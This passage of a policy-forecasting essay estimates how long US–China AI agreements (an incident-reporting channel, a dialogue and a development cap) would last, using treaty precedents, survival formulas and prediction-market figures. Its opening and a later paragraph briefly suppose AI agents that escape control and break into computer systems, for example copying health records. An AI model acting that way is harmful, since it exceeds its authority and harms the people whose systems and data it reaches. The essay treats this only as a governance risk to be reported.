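An agent that breaks into a computer system leaves traces in logs, but nobody may notice them for months, as happened with the Australian health portal. The other side can see a drone's position, speed and markings, and sometimes its weapons, so CNAS considers these suitable subjects for an agreement. It also lists several things that outsiders can't readily verify, including whether a drone is acting on its own or under remote control, which is the part that involves AI.

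Finding out who is responsible is even harder. An agent can run on rented servers in a third country and use stolen passwords. Identifying the model would not reveal who used it, since American and Chinese companies both publish models that anyone can download. The 2015 cyber commitment was also weak because it was hard to establish who was responsible for an attack.

A destroyer captain reported to his navy, but many AI agents belong to companies that neither government commands. The same problem now arises at sea, where CNAS notes that an observer may be unable to tell a state's vessel from a contractor's. Its example is Saildrone, a company that has operated uncrewed vessels under contract for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. Private ownership need not defeat an agreement, though. Private companies run many nuclear power plants, and national regulators require them to report accidents,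 so their governments can give the warnings that the Early Notification Convention requires. An AI agreement would need a similar duty, now missing, for companies to report quickly to a government office that can judge what is serious.

The United States and China may also have less of a shared interest in warning each other about escaped AI agents than the US and Soviet navies had in avoiding collisions. An escaped agent may harm only the country it breaks into, and a warning would embarrass the country it came from. Governments would have more reason to be honest about an AI system that could spread and harm both countries.

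Even if AI agents were as visible as ships, visibility alone would not prevent risky encounters. American and Chinese forces can see each other, yet risky encounters continued after the two sides agreed on detailed rules, and China still objected to the American patrols themselves. China has less reason to refuse to use a channel for civilian AI accidents, because such a channel does not involve military activity that China opposes.

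### Matching three kinds of AI deal to the record

| Feature | Incident channel | Rule on military use | Cap on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Warn the other side after an accident | Limit how armed forces use AI | Stop building beyond a limit |
| Who has to act | Governments, relying on companies | Armed forces | Mostly companies |
| Can the other side see a breach? | Seldom; silence may mean no accident | Only in outward behaviour | Partly, if the limit is on chips or computing power |
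| Do other states matter? | Little | Some | A great deal |
| Closest precedents | 2015 cyber commitment, other US–China channels | Incidents at Sea, or Prevention of Nuclear War | ABM, INF and New START |
| Match with US–China channels | Strong | Strong for visible conduct | Weak |
| Match with narrow US–Soviet agreements | Moderate | Strong for visible conduct | Weak |
| Match with US–Soviet arms limits | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
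| Match with broad conventions | Weak | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate |

The incident channel resembles the 2015 cyber commitment. Both involve the United States and China, rest on parallel statements, cover related subjects, and came with a dialogue and no expiry date. The main difference is that the commitment required China to give up a profitable kind of theft, while the channel requires only a warning, so the channel should be easier to keep. The US–China telephone links and maritime talks are also relevant precedents because they too required little. Unlike the US–Soviet record, they show how these two governments dealt with each other when relations were bad.

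An AI arrangement would closely resemble the 1971 Accidents Measures agreement in content, but less so in every other respect. That agreement is a signed text about weapons in military hands, and each government had a strong reason to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. Some AI accidents would create the same urgency, such as a swarm of armed drones out of control near Taiwan, but an agent copying health records would not. The broad convention on nuclear accidents is a useful model for drafting a duty to report, but its many members' behaviour is weak evidence of whether Beijing would call Washington.

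For military AI, "human involvement" could mean either of two very different rules. A promise that people will take part in every military decision resembles the 1973 promise to avoid nuclear war. Outsiders could not check it and neither government would gain much by renouncing it, so it could last for decades without changing anything. The Biological Weapons Convention is a second precedent, since the Soviet Union stayed in it while running a secret weapons programme. An agreement on how the two countries' drones behave near each other's ships would be much closer to Incidents at Sea and the 2014 memorandum, and the existing maritime talks could review complaints.

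Rules of this kind can be useful even when they fail to prevent a clash. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, but their troops still fought deadly battles there from 2020. CNAS notes that the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of firearms, and says the agreements may have reduced the number of deaths.

A cap on AI is politically similar to the US–Soviet arms limits, since two rivals would each be giving up something they want. The match is weakest on verification. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what the computers in a data centre are training. Inspectors who went inside might see the secrets of companies and armed forces that use the same machines. Limits on chips or computing power would be easier to check than limits on software, because chips are physical objects, but inspections could still expose secrets. The Chemical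 Weapons Convention shows that governments will let international inspectors into private plants, but they agreed to this for weapons that had lost much of their military value, while AI is becoming more valuable.

On these grounds a cap looks more fragile than the average arms limit. But a signed cap may be less fragile than this suggests, because the two governments would probably sign only if they had found an acceptable way to check it or if something had frightened them both. Most proposals meet neither condition. If fear led them to sign, though, it might fade before the five years were up.

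## What probability does each record give?

Judging by the records from the day of signature onward, the AI incident channel has about a two-in-three chance of still existing in September 2031. On the same basis, a cap on AI development would have a slightly better than even chance of being in force five years after signature, and the new dialogue has less than a one-in-four chance of holding every session until September 2029. Looking only at agreements already in operation would raise the estimate for the channel to 98%, mainly because it leaves out the ways a new arrangement can fail before it is properly running.

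### Why the formula adds half an ending

None of the eight working narrow US–Soviet agreements has ended in 378 agreement-years. Dividing zero by 378 gives a hazard rate of zero, which would mean that such an agreement can never end. The usual remedy is to add half an ending to the count. With $d$ endings in $T$ agreement-years, the estimated hazard rate is

$$\hat h=\frac{d+0.5}{T}.$$

The half allows for the possibility that the class has been lucky so far. Its effect is large when $d$ is zero and becomes very small as $d$ grows.

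Astronomers have the same problem when an observer sees few meteors or none. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (Barentsen, Arlt and Fröhlich, 2011) uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives each possible rate $\lambda$ an initial weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. After $n$ meteors, the expected rate is $n+0.5$, even if $n$ is zero. Clark University's *The Poisson process* gives the general formula, $(r_0+k)/(\lambda_0+t)$ for $k$ events in time $t$, where $r_0$ and $\lambda_0$ express the forecaster's initial assumptions. Setting $r_0=0.5$, $\lambda_0=0$ and $t=1$ gives the meteor formula.

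Adding half an ending is one of several conventions. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) describes a common alternative with initial weights proportional to $1/\lambda$, which breaks down when no events have been observed. Adding a whole ending instead of half would double the narrow agreements' estimated hazard rate, but only from 0.13% to 0.26%.

To get from a rate to a forecast, suppose first that the true rate $\lambda$ were known. An agreement would then survive $t$ years with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Since the rate isn't known, the forecaster averages this over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. The average works out as

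$$S(t)=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{d+0.5}.$$

For the narrow agreements over five years, this is $(378.2/383.2)^{0.5}$, or 99.3%.

### The four records in the formula

| Record | Endings | Agreement-years or joint years | Yearly hazard rate | Five-year survival once in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow US–Soviet agreements | 0 | 378.2 | 0.13% | 99% |
| US–Soviet arms limits | 6 | 189.9 | 3.4% | 84% |
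| US–China channels | 0 | 111.7 | 0.45% | 98% |
| Five weapons conventions, US and China both parties | 0 | 180.5 | 0.28% | 99% |

The arms limits' hazard rate is about 26 times that of the narrow agreements. On the lenient count, with three endings in about 176 years, the arms limits' hazard rate falls to 2.0% and their five-year survival chance rises to 91%. Counting the cyber commitment as ended in October 2017 changes the US–China figures by a similar amount. With one ending in about 103 years, the hazard rate is 1.5% and the five-year survival chance is 93%.

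The estimates from the worldwide treaty counts again assume that the average ratification had been in place for 20 years. Schmidt's 572 unilateral exits in about 1.49 million party-years give a yearly exit rate of 0.039% per party. For the United States and China together, the rate is about 0.077%, so the chance that both stay for five years is 99.6%. If unilateral exits equal 1.9% of ratifications, the upper estimate from Helfer's data, that chance is 99.0%. If the average ratification had been in place for only ten years, the two chances fall to 99.2% and 98.1%.

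The United States has left about nine times as many formal organisations as the average country, partly because it had more chances to. If its exit rate from treaties were also nine times the average, the chance that both countries stay for five years would fall to between 95% and 98%, still assuming 20 years of membership. So even under this pessimistic assumption, the multilateral data suggest that neither country is likely to leave once both have joined.

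### Most of those years came late in an agreement's life

These survival figures apply to an agreement that is already operating, but the US and China were still setting up the AI incident channel in November 2026, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Most of the record also comes from old agreements, since 338 of the 378 agreement-years for the narrow US–Soviet agreements came after an agreement's fifth anniversary. We can learn something about habits and sunk costs from the hotline's sixtieth year, but little about whether a new channel will survive its first change of president. The first five years of the eight agreements provide only 40 agreement-years. None of the agreements ended in that time, which gives a five-year survival chance of 94%. That figure leaves out the Joint Data Exchange Center, which never opened.

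We can deal with both problems more simply by counting how many of the listed agreements, including those that never operated, were in force five years after signature. To allow for small samples, we add half a success and half a failure, so 8 successes in 9 agreements become 8.5 in 10, or 85%.

| Record | In force after five years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow US–Soviet agreements | 8 of 9 | 85% |
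| US–China channels | 5 of 6 | 79% |
| US–Soviet arms limits | 6 of 11 | 54% |
| Weapons conventions that the US and China both signed | 1 of 3 | 38% |

The cyber commitment is the only US–China channel that counts as a failure, because its dialogue had lapsed well before the commitment's fifth anniversary in 2020. The leaders' hotline counts as a success, although its condition in 2003 is poorly documented.

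The arms limits look much worse on this count. All five failures were agreements that the two governments signed but did not bring into force within five years. None of the nine limits that came into force ended within the five years that followed, though SALT I expired on the fifth anniversary of its entry into force.

The same problem is more extreme for the conventions. The United States and China both signed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Five years after both had signed, only the Chemical Weapons Convention bound them both. The United States took 13 years to ratify the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and neither country has ratified the test ban. Broad conventions therefore look safest if the count starts when both countries are bound, and weakest if it starts when they sign. With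 only three cases, the 38% estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction.

### Will the channel still exist in September 2031?

The channel resembles earlier US–China channels most and the arms limits least, so it is reasonable to give the US–China record a weight of 60%, the narrow US–Soviet agreements 25%, the conventions 10% and the arms limits 5%. The weighted average is

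$$0.60(78.6)+0.25(85.0)+0.10(37.5)+0.05(54.2)=74.9\%.$$

This estimate is probably too high, because the list of US–China channels leaves out the nuclear talks of November 2023 and the AI talks of May 2024, which each stopped after one meeting. Neither had a founding agreement, but the AI incident channel has little more on paper than they did.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how the AI talks failed. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the team did not seem particularly interested. The cyber dialogue also faded after a change of president, in 2017. The next inauguration is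 in January 2029, in the middle of the channel's five years.

Adding both sets of talks as failures brings the US–China record to 5 successes in 8, an estimate of 61%, and lowers the weighted average to 64%. This may be slightly harsh, because neither set of talks is five years old yet and the governments started a new AI dialogue in 2026, which would count as a successor under the question's terms. Adding only the nuclear talks gives 69%.

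### Will the dialogue hold every session until September 2029?

Military or nuclear talks between the United States and China broke down or shrank for political reasons six times in 28.9 years. The same formula puts the yearly rate at $6.5/28.9$, or 22%, and the chance of avoiding such a break for the 2.8 years from December 2026 to September 2029 at

$$\left(\frac{28.9}{31.7}\right)^{6.5}=55\%.$$

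That could be too low for this dialogue, because economic officials run it and a dispute over Taiwan might not disrupt it. But sessions can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a disputed agenda or a full calendar. The annual meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement took place in 6 of its first 10 calendar years, which gives an adjusted rate of 59%. If each year were independent, the chance of three meetings in a row would be 21%.

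New US–China dialogues have done even worse. The maritime talks did not meet in their second year, the cyber dialogue missed a session in its second year, and the nuclear and AI talks each stopped after one round. None of the four succeeded, which gives an estimate of 10%. The 21% figure is the most useful of the three because it counts missed meetings whatever the cause and doesn't rely on talks that had no schedule.

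The Incidents at Sea reviews give a much higher figure. If 1985 was the only interruption, the chance of getting through 2.8 years without one is 93%. If the two navies also skipped the 2014 review and stopped meeting in 2022, the chance is 83%. The other two records contain no usable count of missed meetings, only of agreements that ended. The chance that an agreement lasts through the same period is 91% for the arms limits and 99% for the conventions. The chance that meetings continue without interruption is at most this high, since governments can stop attending while remaining parties.

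Weighting the US–China figure at 80% and the midpoint of the naval range at 20% gives an average of 34%. This does not account for the promised November session, which neither government had confirmed by 4 December and both would have to confirm by the end of the month. If the chance that both do so is one half, replacing the first meeting in each record with this requirement lowers the average to 23%. If the chance is one in four, the average falls to 11%.

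### Will a cap be in force five years after signature?

For a cap, the arms limits deserve the most weight. If they get 60%, the conventions 20% and the two records of channels 10% each, the weighted average is 55%, using the corrected US–China figure.

How the two governments bring the cap into force could matter more than the weights. If the cap needed a Senate vote, the American signature might have little effect for years. A cap that took effect on signature, as the Incidents at Sea agreement did, would avoid that vote, and the arms-limit record would then give it a probability of about 84%. It would still face the verification problems that make AI harder to limit than missile silos.

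There is also a reason to estimate a probability above the historical average. Finke argues that governments willing to negotiate a limit on AI would probably share a strong belief in its dangers, and notes that a similar belief led states to accept intrusive nuclear inspections. A signature would therefore be evidence of unusual concern on both sides. But Washington and Moscow also feared nuclear war when they signed SALT II and START II, and neither treaty came into force.

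### How much the weights matter

Only the weights change in the table below. The dialogue figures use only the US–China and naval records and exclude the test of the November session.

| Weights | Channel | Dialogue | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 64% | 34% | 55% |
| Closest record only | 61% | 21% | 54% |
| Equal weight on every record used | 59% | 54% | 59% |
| US–China and US–Soviet weights swapped | 73% | 75% | 55% |
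| Conventions at 40%, the others scaled down | 55% | – | 50% |

The forecasts for the channel and the cap stay within fairly narrow ranges, partly because averaging hides disagreement between the records. Their estimates for the channel run from 38% to 85%. The ranges still show that two forecasters with quite different views about precedents could end up ten points apart.

The dialogue, by contrast, has a 21% chance if a forecaster expects Beijing to treat scheduled meetings as it has in the past, and a 75% chance if the forecaster expects Beijing to treat them as the Soviet navy did. The evidence favours the first assumption, because none of the three breaks in the military and nuclear talks since 2021 was about the subject under discussion.

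### Agreements that fail together

The formula treats each agreement-year as a separate test, but agreements between the same two governments can fail for the same reason. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says two-party agreements such as the START treaties can avoid the gridlock of larger negotiations but may break down after events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In the extreme case, all eight narrow US–Soviet agreements would survive or fail together, so they would count as one test lasting 63.5 years, the age of the hotline. That would raise the estimated annual hazard rate from 0.13% to 0.79% and lower the estimated five-year survival probability from 99% to 96%. Treating the US–China channels as a single 28.9-year test lowers their five-year survival probability from 98% to 92%.

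Dependence among the narrow agreements widens the uncertainty about their yearly hazard rate more than it changes the central estimate. If their record counts as 378 independent years, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is above 0.5%. If it counts as a single 63.5-year test, that one-in-twenty limit rises to 3.0%, which is close to the estimated rate for the arms limits and would mean an 86% chance of surviving five years. The narrow agreements' long peacetime record therefore can't rule out a substantial risk.

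Dependence also matters when forecasting several outcomes. The channel and the dialogue come from the same summit and run through the same officials, so one quarrel could end both. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance that both survive and the chance that both fail.

### Choosing the record after seeing the answer

The same method gives very different probabilities depending on which record is used, even when the counting is correct. The narrow US–Soviet agreements already in operation give a 99% chance that the channel will last five years, a figure someone could cite to reassure the public. The newest comparable US–China efforts are the cyber dialogue, the nuclear talks and the AI talks. All three stopped, so the adjusted success rate is half a success in four, or 13%, which someone could cite to dismiss the channel.

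The simplest protection against bias is to fix the list of cases and the test of success before counting, and to publish the result from every plausible list. Weights should also be set before counting, because anyone who has seen the tallies can choose weights that move the average towards a preferred number. For the same reason, trying very different weights is a better test of the result than carefully defending one set.

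Governments may also choose precedents selectively. Finke expects states to have more confidence in treaty conditions that have worked before. Copying a good clause is sensible, but an official who cites the renewal clause in the Incidents at Sea Agreement as proof that a new agreement will last has picked an agreement already known to have lasted.

### What forecasters have predicted

Most published forecasts on US–China AI agreements cover whether the two countries will make a deal, not how long it will last. The ones below also predate the September 2026 summit. The largest group of forecasters, 144 people on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, gave a 9% chance on 4 June 2026 that the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Multiplying that by the 55% estimate that a signed cap would last five years gives about a 5% chance that the two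 countries will sign a cap before 2029 and still have it in force five years later.

Two older Metaculus questions come closer to measuring what happens after signature. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the United States and China will have signed such a treaty by a given year. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about whether they will be bound by one. The last column of the table gives the number of forecasters where known.

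| Question and date | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Signed, later in 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
| Party to, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | – |
| Party to, another date in 2025 | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |

The second and fourth rows both come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, so they describe the same moment. Dividing 16 by 26 and 25 by 40 gives about 62% each time. The two crowds therefore seem to have expected roughly that share of signed treaties to bind both countries by the same date, which is close to the 55% from the historical records. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the crowds were small, may not have been the same people, and were considering any treaty that monitors AI, which could require much less than a cap.

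Participation is even lower on the prediction market Manifold. In March 2026, ten traders there gave a 6% chance that the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research to reduce extinction risks. Nine traders gave a 23% chance of an enforced international moratorium on frontier AI before 2034. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25% chance of such a commitment by the end of 2027, but that figure is almost useless to a forecaster because nobody had traded on it, and the automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7%.

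A market listed by Struct covered only whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026, and seven traders had put $72 into it.

Forecasters have given a new multilateral body a higher chance than a US–China limit. Metaculus' *Will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* asks about a body with at least three G7 members before 2029. In July 2026, 86 people gave it a 35% chance, compared with the 9% for a US–China limit. However, a body with Canada, France and Japan as members would count even without the United States or China, and it would not have to limit anything.

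Foreign policy specialists seem to doubt that a multilateral treaty can bypass the two powers. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 362 people, conducted between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The largest group thought a US–China agreement was the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral one. More than 80% expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The respondents were Council members and contacts at partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, so the survey is little evidence of how Chinese specialists see the prospects. In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, they call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect".
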